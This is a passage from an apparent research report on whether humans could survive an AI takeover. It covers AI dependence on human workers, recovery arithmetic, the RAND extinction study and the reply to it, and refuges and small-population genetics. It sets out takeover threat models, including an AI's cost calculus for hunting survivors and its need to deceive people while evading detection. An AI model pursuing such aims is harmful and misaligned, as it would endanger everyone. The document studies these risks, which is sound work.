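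This gives some leverage to the people who run power stations and chip factories, but hardly any to people on a remote island. The workers would also have to refuse together, because the AI might need only some of them. In the 2026 debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, guessed that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. That many people would be hard to coerce, but if an AI needed only a thousand, it could rely on those who were frightened or willing.

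Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra, put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. Lee's median estimate was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

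Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their intelligence, which is improving fast. Lee sees their bodies as the bigger obstacle. Robot hands have nothing like a human sense of touch, and a robot's elbow motor might wear out after a week, while a human body heals itself and can work for decades. Lee also remembers visiting a company whose delivery robots seemed to work so well that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company is much bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

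Lee and Cotra also disagree about whether AIs could replace what chip workers know. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that the shortage of AI chips makes it profitable to train AIs in these skills, and that a clever enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment also suggests that survivors of a takeover would have even more trouble restarting the factories, because there would be far fewer of them.

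Recent figures give some support to both of them. Counterpoint Research counted more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026). Yang Liang (2026), writing on the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that shipments in the first half of the year were nearly four times those of a year earlier. But over 60% of the first-half robots went into entertainment, research, education and data collection. Only about 4,000 went into manufacturing (13%) or warehouses and logistics (5%).

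Factories seem able to make humanoid robots faster than businesses can find work for them. The Chinese company PrimeBOT went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks (Zhang, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, 2026). The logistics company GXO plans to deploy up to 1,000 humanoids over four years, and only if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

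If manufacturers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and shipments double every year, the cumulative total will pass ten million in 2033. If shipments quadruple every year, it will pass ten million in 2030. Either rate would fit Cotra's forecast if each robot could replace a worker and the early ones were still running, but Lee has doubts about both conditions.

Automation would free an AI's growth from the limits of human labour well before it took away people's power to stop the machines. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. But if the task were essential, those workers could still halt all production by refusing to do it.

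People would not necessarily stay in control just because the AI depended on them. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world securely while relying on people for important physical work. Lee describes a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly what an AI tells them. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace them, though Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Such an AI would have strong reasons to keep its workers alive and prevent them from leaving.

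### Siding with one AI against another

If several AIs held power, one of them might want human allies. People could offer labour, land or information about what another AI was doing, and ask for protection in return. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether the future will contain one superintelligence or many, suggests that several would be safer for humanity because people would be less likely to lose all their power.

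The paper also models which of these futures is more likely, based on how long an AI needs to develop an attack, how long its target needs to develop a defence, and how far behind the target starts. If defences keep up with attacks, rival AIs can coexist for a long time, and human help might be useful to them. If one AI can strike before the others are ready, humans will soon have no rival AIs left to ally with.

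Soares expects a single AI to win quickly. A commenter on the post thinks there may well be several AIs, which would probably still combine to disempower people. Colonial powers fought each other and still took over other people's countries. Rival AIs might likewise agree to divide the gains without consulting humans.

Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because the AIs might seize people's resources or expand too fast to spare them. Rivalry between AIs would therefore put people in more danger, while also giving them something to bargain with.

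An alliance also requires trust. Before a takeover, people have courts, contracts and property law, so their promises to an AI can be hard to break. Survivors would have none of these, and an AI that won with their help could abandon them afterward. The alliance would last only while the AI still needed something from the survivors or faced another rival.

### Outlasting an AI that fails

An AI might wear out, destroy itself in a war with other AIs, or achieve its goal and stop. Humans who had survived until then, in a place its industry had not ruined, would have the planet back without needing to defeat the AI.

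The wait could be short if the AI had killed the workers it depended on too early. Without people, much of the power grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and by AI Impacts' figures most of the chips would wear out within about seven years. A cautious AI with long-term goals wouldn't take this risk, so the AI would have to overestimate its abilities or not care about its future. AI Impacts notes that some people kill others and then themselves, so an intelligent being can act without caring about its future.

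A reader of the AI Impacts piece objects that it overstates the AI's difficulties and misses obvious partial solutions. One such solution would be for an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann to start again on one chip, with a solar panel and two robots. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and chips might last much longer than usual if the AI kept them cool and clean. Abandoned buildings would contain millions of both. The AI could use each robot to repair the other, run more copies of itself on the chips it found, and take as long as it liked to learn how to make new ones. Nobody has shown that robots could do this, but if they could, losing the grid would only set the AI back.

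An AI that seemed to have stopped might also restart. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could lie dormant after people contained it, then start again when they restored power and networks. Survivors who had waited decades for the machines to stop would face the same danger when they switched the machines back on. Replacing the computers and networks would be much safer, but survivors would have lost the industry that makes them.

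Survivors might have to wait far longer for a self-sufficient AI to fail. Cotra thinks a population of such AIs could probably live and grow for centuries. It would have to keep finding new materials and sources of power, cope with the heat and pollution from its factories, and protect itself from solar storms. It might fail at any of these, but there is little basis for estimating when. If it failed because it had overheated the planet, the survivors would probably have died first.

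### How long recovery would take

Suppose that 1,000 people survive and that their number grows by 1% a year. After t years there are 1,000 × 1.01^t of them. To find when they reach a million, set this equal to 1,000,000 and take logarithms:

t = ln(1,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 694 years

The table gives the time to reach a million from other starting points and at other rates.

| Survivors at the start | 1% growth a year | 2% growth a year | 3% growth a year |
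|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 694 years | 349 years | 234 years |
| 10,000 | 463 years | 233 years | 156 years |
| 100,000 | 231 years | 116 years | 78 years |

World population grew fastest in the 1960s, at a little over 2% a year, so 3% would be very fast for people without modern medicine. A million people might also be too few to rebuild advanced industry. If running a chip industry took ten million people, the low end of Cotra's guess about today's AIs, 1,000 survivors growing at 1% a year would take about 930 years to reach that number. Survivors would need fewer people if they had working robots and could trust the software.

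An industry that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, while a population of 1,000 people growing at 1% a year reaches 1,105. The people would fall behind even if industry grew much more slowly. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, according to *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). At that rate, the AI's robots would multiply a thousandfold in about 60 years, while the 1,000 people would become roughly 1,800.

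Survivors therefore cannot outgrow an AI that is still expanding. If the AI has stopped expanding, they do not have to recover quickly. Seven centuries is a short time for a species some 300,000 years old, and a group that took that long to recover could still rebuild a civilisation.

### Too weak to hunt, too weak to matter

The AI has no reason to hunt survivors who are too weak to threaten it, but those survivors cannot take back control. Survivors who could take back control give the AI good reason to act first. Whether survivors could pose some threat without prompting an attack depends on how much trouble it would be for the AI to deal with them.

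Let p be the chance that a group would eventually overthrow the AI if left alone, L what the AI would lose if that happened, and C the resources it would take to remove or guard the group. An AI that cares only about its own gains and losses will remove or guard the group when p × L is greater than C, so it will leave alone only groups for which p is less than C/L.

If a group's success could make the AI lose everything, and dealing with the group would take a billionth of the AI's resources, the AI would ignore the group only if its chance of success was below one in a billion. A weak AI with few robots might have to spend 1% of its resources to deal with a group in difficult country, so it could ignore a group with nearly a 1% chance. If a hundred such groups acted independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. But the AI could use the machines it built to find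 one group to find the others too, so dealing with all hundred would probably take much less than a hundred times the resources needed for one.

The formula assumes that the AI judges the danger correctly. If it underestimates a group, it may leave the group alone for too long. The formula also leaves out any concern the AI might have for people. Such concern might lead it to tolerate a somewhat greater risk, although it could usually remove the risk by guarding them.

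Some groups of survivors could change the AI's behavior slightly without threatening its control. If driving a town out of its valley would take more resources than the valley was worth, the AI might build its factories elsewhere, which would matter a great deal to the townspeople. The town would lose this protection once the AI had enough machines to clear the valley easily.

People whose work the AI needs are the clearest middle case. They can harm it by refusing to work, and killing them would also deprive it of their work. Many of them would live under its control and so wouldn't be survivors in this report's sense, but a free town that repaired the AI's power lines in exchange for being left alone would count. This arrangement would protect the town only until robots could do the repairs. Cotra forecasts that AIs will probably not need such a town by 2036, while Lee forecasts that they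 will more likely than not still need human workers in 2070.

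## Scenario studies of whether an AI could reach everyone

An AI that tried to kill everyone might fail to reach them all. In scenario studies of this possibility, researchers take a known danger, assume somebody is using it to try to kill every human, and estimate whether anyone would survive.

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, doubted both that AI could wipe out humanity and that forecasts of the probability were much use to governments. So they tried to work out in detail how an AI might do it, leaving aside whether it would want to. They counted only the death of every human as extinction.

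Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. One sound counterexample would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. Because the threat must be conclusive, the hypothesis offers little reassurance even if it stands, since a scenario that might kill everyone doesn't refute it if nobody can tell whether it would.

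### What the RAND team found

The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale changes to the climate), and reached a different answer for each.

The finding on nuclear weapons was the most reassuring. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads in total. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive, because people are too numerous and spread out to target and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report, whose team could find "no plausible way" for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction with these weapons.

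The team could not decide whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle for an AI would be that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would then have to take further action against each of them.

Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer argues in Scientific American that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if an AI sped it up, because people could still move to cooler places, including the poles. But the team concluded that somebody could in principle heat the planet until nowhere was cool enough to live. They called this "a true extinction threat", but said an AI's part in it was unclear.

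Living far apart would do little to protect people from this kind of heating, or from the waste heat of an AI's industry, whereas a weapon or a disease has to reach them.

### The arithmetic of dispersal

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. If N people are alive before a catastrophe and it kills a fraction f of them, then

survivors = N × (1 − f)

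If 99.99% of 8 billion people died, 800,000 would survive. Each additional nine in the percentage divides the number of survivors by ten.

| Share of people killed | Survivors out of 8 billion | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | The world's population in about 1750 |
| 99% | 80 million | Slightly fewer people than live in Germany |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | About as many people as live in Bhutan |
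| 99.9999% | 8,000 | A small town |
| 99.99999999% | Fewer than one | |

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994% of people to reach that threshold, and about 99.99999999% to leave no survivors.

The survivors' prospects depend on where they are as well as how many there are. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors. Only about one in 20 villages of 500 people would have any, and that person would usually be alone. If the 800,000 survivors worldwide were spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, each would have about 170 square kilometres. But 800,000 survivors could also be the whole populations of remote districts that the catastrophe never touched, with their families, farms and clinics intact. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people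 could eventually revive the species, which is much more plausible if they already live together.

A disease also can kill only the people who catch it. If it reaches a fraction r of a population of N and kills a fraction d of the people it reaches, N × (1 − r × d) people survive. Even if it killed everyone it reached, missing one person in 10,000 would leave 800,000 survivors out of 8 billion. Isolated communities matter so much in the RAND team's analysis because even a deadlier disease would still have to reach them.

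Dispersal offers less protection against several dangers combined. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the RAND team argue that a capable adversary might realistically combine methods, and that each method could then be less lethal. Suppose two disasters would each kill 99% of people, and surviving one doesn't affect a person's chance of surviving the other. Together they would leave 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.01, or 800,000 people, as many as a single disaster that kills 99.99%. Three 99% disasters would leave 8,000 people, and five would leave fewer than one.

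Real disasters would not be independent of one another. People who escape one because they live somewhere remote may escape another for the same reason, so more would survive than the multiplication suggests. But an adversary that knew who had survived could target them, leaving fewer. The calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how quickly a large margin of survivors can disappear.

The RAND team warn that even a viable surviving population could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. If the survivors had a 1% chance of dying out each year, they would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To improve those odds, they would have to reduce the yearly risk, for instance by growing in number and spreading out again.

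### What an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of killing everyone, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping while it avoided detection, and the ability to keep operating once there were no people to maintain it. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely difficult. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

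These obstacles apply to an AI attacking a world that people still run. They would protect survivors much less after a full takeover, because an AI with effectively all power would already control the physical systems it needed and would have no government left to hide from. It might still depend on human workers. The RAND team expected that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on would almost certainly shut down. This dependence would be a serious obstacle today, though Cotra and Lee disagree about how long it will remain one.

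Geoengineering may also be an exception to the rule that the AI must keep operating. According to Vermeer, the causes of the heating could persist for hundreds or thousands of years, so the heating might keep killing people long after the AI stopped working.

The team found that extinction was not plausible in any of the three scenarios unless an actor deliberately sought it. This finding applies only to those scenarios and does not cover an AI that makes Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of industrial expansion, without caring whether anyone dies.

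### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works on public awareness of these risks, published a reply titled *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It makes three main objections, some more relevant than others to the RAND team's question.

The Observatory concludes that an AI could take control by doing far less than directly killing every human. Conquerors usually need only show enough strength to end resistance, as Germany did when the Netherlands surrendered in 1940. An AI might also manipulate what people believe, or pay them to do what it needs.

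This objection is surely right, but it doesn't contradict the RAND team, who asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it could take power. A reader defended the study on these grounds in the comments, accusing the Observatory of changing the question. The objection is even encouraging for the prospects of survivors, because if an AI can win while killing very few people, billions may be alive when the takeover ends. Their fate would then depend on what the AI does next.

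The argument about time is more relevant. The Observatory argues that once an AI is in control, it can cause extinction by any means and over any period. When the reader objected that being in control would not make weapons more effective, the reply was that an AI would be in no hurry and have billions of years. The reader has a point about the weapons. But several of the obstacles the RAND team identified concern secrecy and access, and an AI in control would already have overcome these. It could also try again if its first attempt missed some people.

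A low chance of being found each year would delay the discovery of hidden groups but would not make them safe from an AI that kept searching. As a simple model, suppose that 1,000 groups are in hiding and that each year the AI finds a tenth of those that remain. After t years, 1,000 × 0.9^t are left, which is about five after 50 years and one after 66. If the AI finds only one in a hundred each year, it takes about 690 years to reduce the number to one.

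The model assumes that no new groups form. If the AI located 1% of groups a year while the remaining groups formed new ones at 2% a year, the number of groups would grow. The model also assumes that the AI never stops searching. Having billions of years would help the AI find people only if it had a reason to spend some of them searching, and the Observatory's argument about time does not include one.

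The Observatory's remaining objection is that the RAND team considered only nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, and didn't explain why a future AI would limit itself to these. In the Observatory's view, the team was in effect trying to predict what something much cleverer than themselves would do. The same reader replied that even a superintelligence would have a limited set of tools, and that the obvious first step would be to name a strategy the team had missed.

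This objection weakens the RAND team's reassuring findings more than their worrying ones. Even if existing nuclear arsenals probably can't kill everyone, a superintelligence might have another way to do it. The possibility of unknown technology doesn't weaken the finding that known technology could make the whole planet too hot for people. The Observatory treats the study as though the team had found extinction highly unlikely in all three scenarios. That fairly describes their view of nuclear weapons, but they left the question about pathogens open and called geoengineering a true threat.

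The two sides also disagree about how an AI would get physical work done. The Observatory notes that the RAND team thought capable, general-purpose robots would have to be common before an AI could carry out a pathogen attack, and answers that an AI could hire or persuade people instead. That might be enough at the start, but it would help less once the only people left were in communities that had cut themselves off, so robots probably matter most for reaching the last survivors.

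Despite its criticism, the Observatory agreed with the study's focus on what an AI could do rather than what it would want, and thought the full report took the dangers more seriously than Vermeer's article did.

### What would have to happen after a collapse

The RAND team began with particular dangers, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki, in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, start from extinction and ask what someone who predicts it would have to show. A failure-mode analysis traces how something could go wrong, how the damage could spread, and which safeguards would have to fail. Theirs describes no methods of attack and estimates no probabilities.

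A local failure could become a global one because essential systems depend on each other. Electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics keep food and medicine moving. A failure in one can spread to the others, and can get worse when the damage delays repairs. For example, if the telephones are down, engineers take longer to restore the power that the telephones need. Research on linked networks shows that they can fail together in this way.

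But people depend on such networks to very different degrees. A city may run short of food within days of losing deliveries, while a village that grows its own food and draws water from a well may be largely unaffected for some time. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that a process capable of devastating global institutions would need "an additional mechanism" to eliminate all the survivors.

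They don't say what it might be. The RAND study suggests candidates such as further attacks on isolated communities, a change to the climate that affects everyone, or a later disaster that kills the weakened survivors. An AI that still relied on human industry would find further attacks difficult, because the collapse would have weakened it too.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the distinction between collapse and extinction in the language of probability. Let F be some hazardous process, such as an AI takeover, and let E_bio be the event that no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. The chance of avoiding extinction, given that the process happens, is

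Q_bio = P(not E_bio | F)

The vertical bar means "given". Greenblatt's estimate that humanity would have about a 75% chance of surviving a takeover is roughly an estimate of Q_bio, although Greenblatt defines extinction a little differently. Sienicki and Sienicki define two similar quantities: Q_civ, the chance of avoiding a permanent loss of the capacity for civilisation, and Q_agency, the chance of avoiding a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

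A low Q_bio means that extinction is likely, not that it has happened. A group that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, and predicting that it will die out requires assumptions about biology and the technology it has left. The period also matters, since a group might be very likely to last 50 years but very unlikely to last 5,000.

Any one of the three losses would be an existential catastrophe, so avoiding catastrophe means avoiding all three. In 100 imaginary takeovers, people might survive in 90, keep or regain the capacity for civilisation in 70, and keep or regain their influence in 40. Multiplying 90%, 70% and 40% gives about a 25% chance of avoiding all three losses. But if people who keep or regain their influence always avoid the other two losses as well, the three outcomes are not independent, and the correct chance is 40%.

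They then separate sudden disasters from gradual ones. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E an existential catastrophe, and Q_cat the chance of avoiding E given that C happens. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C)

Suppose, using invented figures, that C has a 10% chance of happening and that humanity then has a 60% chance of avoiding all three permanent losses. The first part of the sum is 10% × 40%, or 4%. If there is another 3% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any such catastrophe, the total is 7%. Better shelters might reduce the 4% but would not reduce the 3%, because there is no disaster to shelter from when people gradually hand over power to AIs.

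The formula also helps explain how the chance of surviving a takeover could fall while the world became safer. Suppose ten of 100 possible futures contain a takeover. In six of the ten the AI is weak, and humanity survives in five of those. In the other four the AI is strong, and humanity survives in one. The chance of surviving a takeover is therefore six in ten. If better safeguards prevented all the takeovers by weak AIs, that chance would drop to one in four, although the number of futures that end in extinction would fall from four to three. A low estimate of Q_bio might mean that people have already prevented the takeovers that would have been easiest to survive.

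Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that anyone who claims that AI would cause extinction must explain how the harm would reach that point, and why both the safeguards and the remaining chances of survival would fail. They suggest that researchers study smaller, testable questions, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. But they warn that recovery from a local incident is weak evidence about recovery from a worldwide one. Their framework makes it easier to spot a missing step in an argument for extinction, though it doesn't establish whether an AI could carry out that step.

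### Routes that nobody has thought of

A scenario study can show whether a particular method could reach everyone under certain assumptions. The RAND team's finding on nuclear weapons, for instance, applies to the arsenals that existed in 2025, so a large change in the number of weapons would require a new analysis.

No such study can rule out other routes. A team listing the threats to humanity in 1930 could hardly have assessed nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938. A superintelligence might make discoveries of similar importance, and much faster. This possibility is a reason not to treat the RAND team's three scenarios as a complete list, but it is not evidence that any particular discovery is possible.

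Even an unknown method would have to obey the laws of physics and either reach people where they live or change something they all depend on, such as the air or the temperature. A remote shelter gives people some protection against any method, known or unknown, that depends on finding them.

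## Studies of small populations and shelters on Earth

Survivors whom an AI never finds would still have to grow food, raise children and get through bad years. Biologists have learned a good deal about how long small groups can survive, mostly by studying endangered animals and early humans. There is less research on shelters, and nearly all of it concerns disasters that would not search for survivors, as an AI might.

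### How few people can last

A minimum viable population is the smallest group with a given chance of surviving for a given time. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* uses a 99% chance of surviving 100 years. If the risk stayed the same, a group that just met this standard would have about a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 years and a 37% chance of surviving 10,000. A minimum number for humans therefore means little without the chance and period it is based on.

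Bad luck alone can wipe out a very small group. If a village has ten children in a generation, the chance that they are all boys or all girls is 1 in 512. Over 40 generations, or about 1,000 years, the chance that this happens at least once is nearly 8%. With 20 children in each generation, the chance over the same period is less than 1 in 10,000. A storm that sinks two fishing boats could also kill most of the young men in a village of 50, but would make little difference to a country of a million.

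Inbreeding does its damage more slowly. Most people carry a few gene variants that harm a child only if inherited from both parents. Relatives often carry the same ones, and in a small group everyone eventually becomes related. According to Turchin and Green's *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, a child's risk of birth defects rises from about 3% to between 4 and 5% if the parents are first cousins. Repeated marriages between relatives in Pakistan have doubled infant mortality, which Turchin and Green consider bad but survivable for a population as a whole.

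Geneticists describe a group's exposure to these losses by its effective population size. This is the size of an idealised group that would lose genetic variety by chance at the same rate as the real one. It is usually smaller than the number of people, because some are too young or too old to have children and others never have any. An uneven number of men and women lowers it too. If M men and F women have children, and the group is otherwise ideal, the effective size is

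Nₑ = 4MF / (M + F)

A submarine crew of 150 men and 5 women would have an effective population size of about 19. If the same number of people were split almost evenly between men and women, it would be about 155.

If nobody joins the group, the share of its genetic variety left after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2Nₑ))^t

| Effective size | Variety left after 4 generations (about 100 years) | Variety left after 40 generations (about 1,000 years) |
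|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 67% |
| 100 | 98% | 82% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 96% |

The formula leaves out new mutations, which replace lost genetic variety very slowly. It also assumes that the group stays the same size. A group that grew quickly would soon lose little further variety, so a few generations at low numbers do far less harm than a few hundred generations.

Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid the worst effects of inbreeding and 500 to keep adapting over the long term. Some would double both figures. Turchin and Green point out that the rule leaves out children and old people, so the whole group would have to be larger.

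People in a small population may also have fewer children because they have trouble finding partners and have fewer neighbours to help with hunting or childcare. Biologists call this an Allee effect. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) investigated whether such problems could have killed off the Neanderthals without modern humans playing any part. They simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 over 10,000 years, using birth and death rates like those of recent hunter-gatherers, and ran each setting ten times.

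At the levels of inbreeding damage that other researchers have estimated for modern humans, inbreeding alone threatened only the groups of 50. Allee effects were much more dangerous. In the model, the share of women who give birth each year is

E = 0.33 × N / (N + A)

where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. When A is zero, women have a child every three years and the population grows by nearly 0.8% a year. When A was 301, populations that started at 1,000 died out in all ten simulations. At that size, the effect stretches the gap between births from three years to about four, and the gap gets longer as the population shrinks.

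A four-year gap between births is not unusual, since the average among recent hunter-gatherers ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years. A group of a thousand people might therefore grow or die out depending on ordinary differences in how often they had children. Survivors with some medicine could have longer gaps without dying out, because more of their children would live.

*Living on the edge*, another study of Neanderthals, counts a population as extinct once it falls below 5,000, on the grounds that it could not recover. Vaesen and colleagues' results suggest that no such threshold applies everywhere. Groups well below 5,000 lasted 10,000 years in some simulations, and much larger ones could fail if births were too far apart.

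### Small groups in the past

Writers on extinction often assume that humanity would need about 100 survivors to recover. The figure comes from the economist Hanson (2007), who assumed in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that humanity would recover if 100 people remained close together and would die out within a few generations if fewer did. Hanson called the number somewhat arbitrary, and thought that many thousands might be needed if the survivors lived far apart and couldn't meet. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) quotes a paper in which Jason Matheny adopts Hanson's figure and adds that 100 people would need thousands of years to repopulate Earth.

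Hanson and Matheny rely on the same two genetic studies, which suggest that about 70 people founded the populations of Polynesia and of the Americas. Estimates like these usually give an effective population size, so the actual groups were probably larger. The founders also knew how to live off the land and sea and came to places with plenty of game, but survivors of a catastrophe might have neither advantage.

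A much older case is more disputed. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that the ancestors of everyone alive numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. This period lasted about 4,900 generations, long enough for a population of this effective size to lose about 85% of its genetic variety if mutation added none.

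The method, FitCoal, counts how many genetic variants appear once in the sample, how many appear twice, and so on, then looks for a population history that would produce those counts. But very different histories can produce nearly the same counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline and ran FitCoal on the counts that history would produce. FitCoal wrongly inferred a severe crash, while two methods that use more of the genetic data came close to the true history. Deng and colleagues also found it odd that the crash had shown up in African populations but not in others, because the two shared ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the crash fits the data worse than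 one without it.

The original team replied in July 2026 with a study described in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). They used ten billion simulations to compare FitCoal with mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used to build their milder history. FitCoal calculated the tallies far more accurately, and it detected a crash that mushi missed in simulated data. The team also no longer found a significant difference between African and other populations.

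This addresses the oddity about Africa, and errors in mushi might have affected the test by Deng and colleagues. But a method that finds real crashes could still report false ones, so the question remains open, and fossils don't settle it. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* notes that the many fossils from other parts of the world suggest a limited crash, and that it is hard to see how so few people could have survived. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* describes modern humans as descended from two populations that lived apart for a long time, only one of which went through a sharp bottleneck.

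Animals provide clearer examples. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, used ancient DNA to trace the population of a burrowing rodent in Patagonia. Roughly 2,900 years ago, its effective number of females fell from about 95,000 to under 300. The species then survived for at least 2,000 years with very little genetic diversity.

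All this evidence is biased toward groups that survived a bottleneck, because groups that died out have no descendants for geneticists to test. The known cases show that a small group can recover, but not how many small groups failed.

### Survival without technology

A group large enough to sustain its population can still be far too small to run a power station. Hanson doubts that 100 people could support even a farming society, let alone an industrial one. Their machines would soon break down, and most of their books would describe things they could not make. They might have to start as hunter-gatherers, then take up farming and later industry as their numbers grew.

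Estimates of how long recovery would take differ widely. Hanson thinks that once people were farming and sharing inventions as our ancestors did, they would return to the present population and output within 20,000 years. Turchin and Green think a submarine crew could have a million descendants in about 300 years at best, which would require growth of about 3% a year. Beckstead, drawing on the work of the historian Joel Mokyr, mentions the possibility that industry depended on particular habits of European science and might not appear again.

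The people who could live without industry may not be the ones who would survive the first few years. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes one way everyone might die after a disaster that ruined food supplies. Hunter-gatherers would starve because they don't store food. People in developed countries would have stores, but might not become hunter-gatherers before these ran out.

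A few hundred foragers could keep the human species alive after an AI takeover, but they would be too weak to threaten the AI or take back control.

### The refuges that already exist

A refuge is a place built or suited to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe and help it recover. Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first counted the places that might already serve as unplanned refuges.

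Switzerland had about 300,000 communal bunkers, enough for its population of 7.6 million and a million more, with food for four and a half months. At least nine governments had bunkers for their officials. One of the American ones, Mount Weather, was originally for men only. One private company, Radius Engineering, had built 1,100 shelters and estimated that 10,000 people had access to them. It advertised models that could keep 8 to 200 adults alive for six months to five years. Another company, Vivos, had 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places, and offered a year's food and a store of frozen sperm and eggs.

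The United States also had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014. Each typically carried more than 100 people and could stay underwater for over 90 days. Few crew members were women, because the US Navy had barred women from submarines until 2010.

The last group Beckstead considered was uncontacted peoples, who would not need a bunker. The advocacy organisation Survival International estimated that there were over 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples who prefer to be left alone, though the term is disputed because most have had some contact with outsiders. These peoples know how to live without modern technology. Because they meet so few people, they might also escape a disease that spread everywhere else, but they would be more vulnerable than most if it reached them. Beckstead thought it would be very hard for the kind of catastrophe that refuges could help with to kill all these peoples at once.

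### When a refuge would make a difference

According to Beckstead, building a refuge makes a difference only if a global catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilisation recover when people outside could not do so without them. If a million people survive elsewhere with tools and farmland, for example, 150 more in a bunker may be welcome but probably won't determine the future of the species.

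Beckstead then sorted the catastrophes that other writers had proposed.

| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What refuges could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Overkill" | Runaway AI, alien invasion, runaway nanotechnology | Very little, because the people inside would die too |
| "Underkill" | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Very little, because enough people would survive anyway |
| Very long-term environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | Very little, because the damage would outlast the refuge |
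| Intense destruction that only a refuge could withstand | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs (designed to leave long-lasting radiation) | Save the species in principle, but it is doubtful that everyone else would die |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | Possibly keep a hidden group fed, though others with food might survive too |
| Social collapse | An unprecedented war or pandemic | Possibly keep skilled people together and organised |

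Beckstead found refuges most promising in the last two cases. A refuge would hold only a tiny part of the world's remaining food and skills, but it might be the only place where a coordinated group had both. Even in those cases, Beckstead was somewhat doubtful that refuges would be crucial.

Beckstead puts AI in the first row because such a powerful hostile force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". He doesn't discuss how an AI would find them, or what would happen if it were powerful but indifferent. That row therefore fits a powerful AI that aims to kill everyone, but other kinds of takeover could belong in other rows. An AI whose factories overheated the planet would cause long-term environmental damage. One that took power without killing many people would be closer to underkill, at least at first. A weak AI that started a war before people defeated it could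 cause social collapse.

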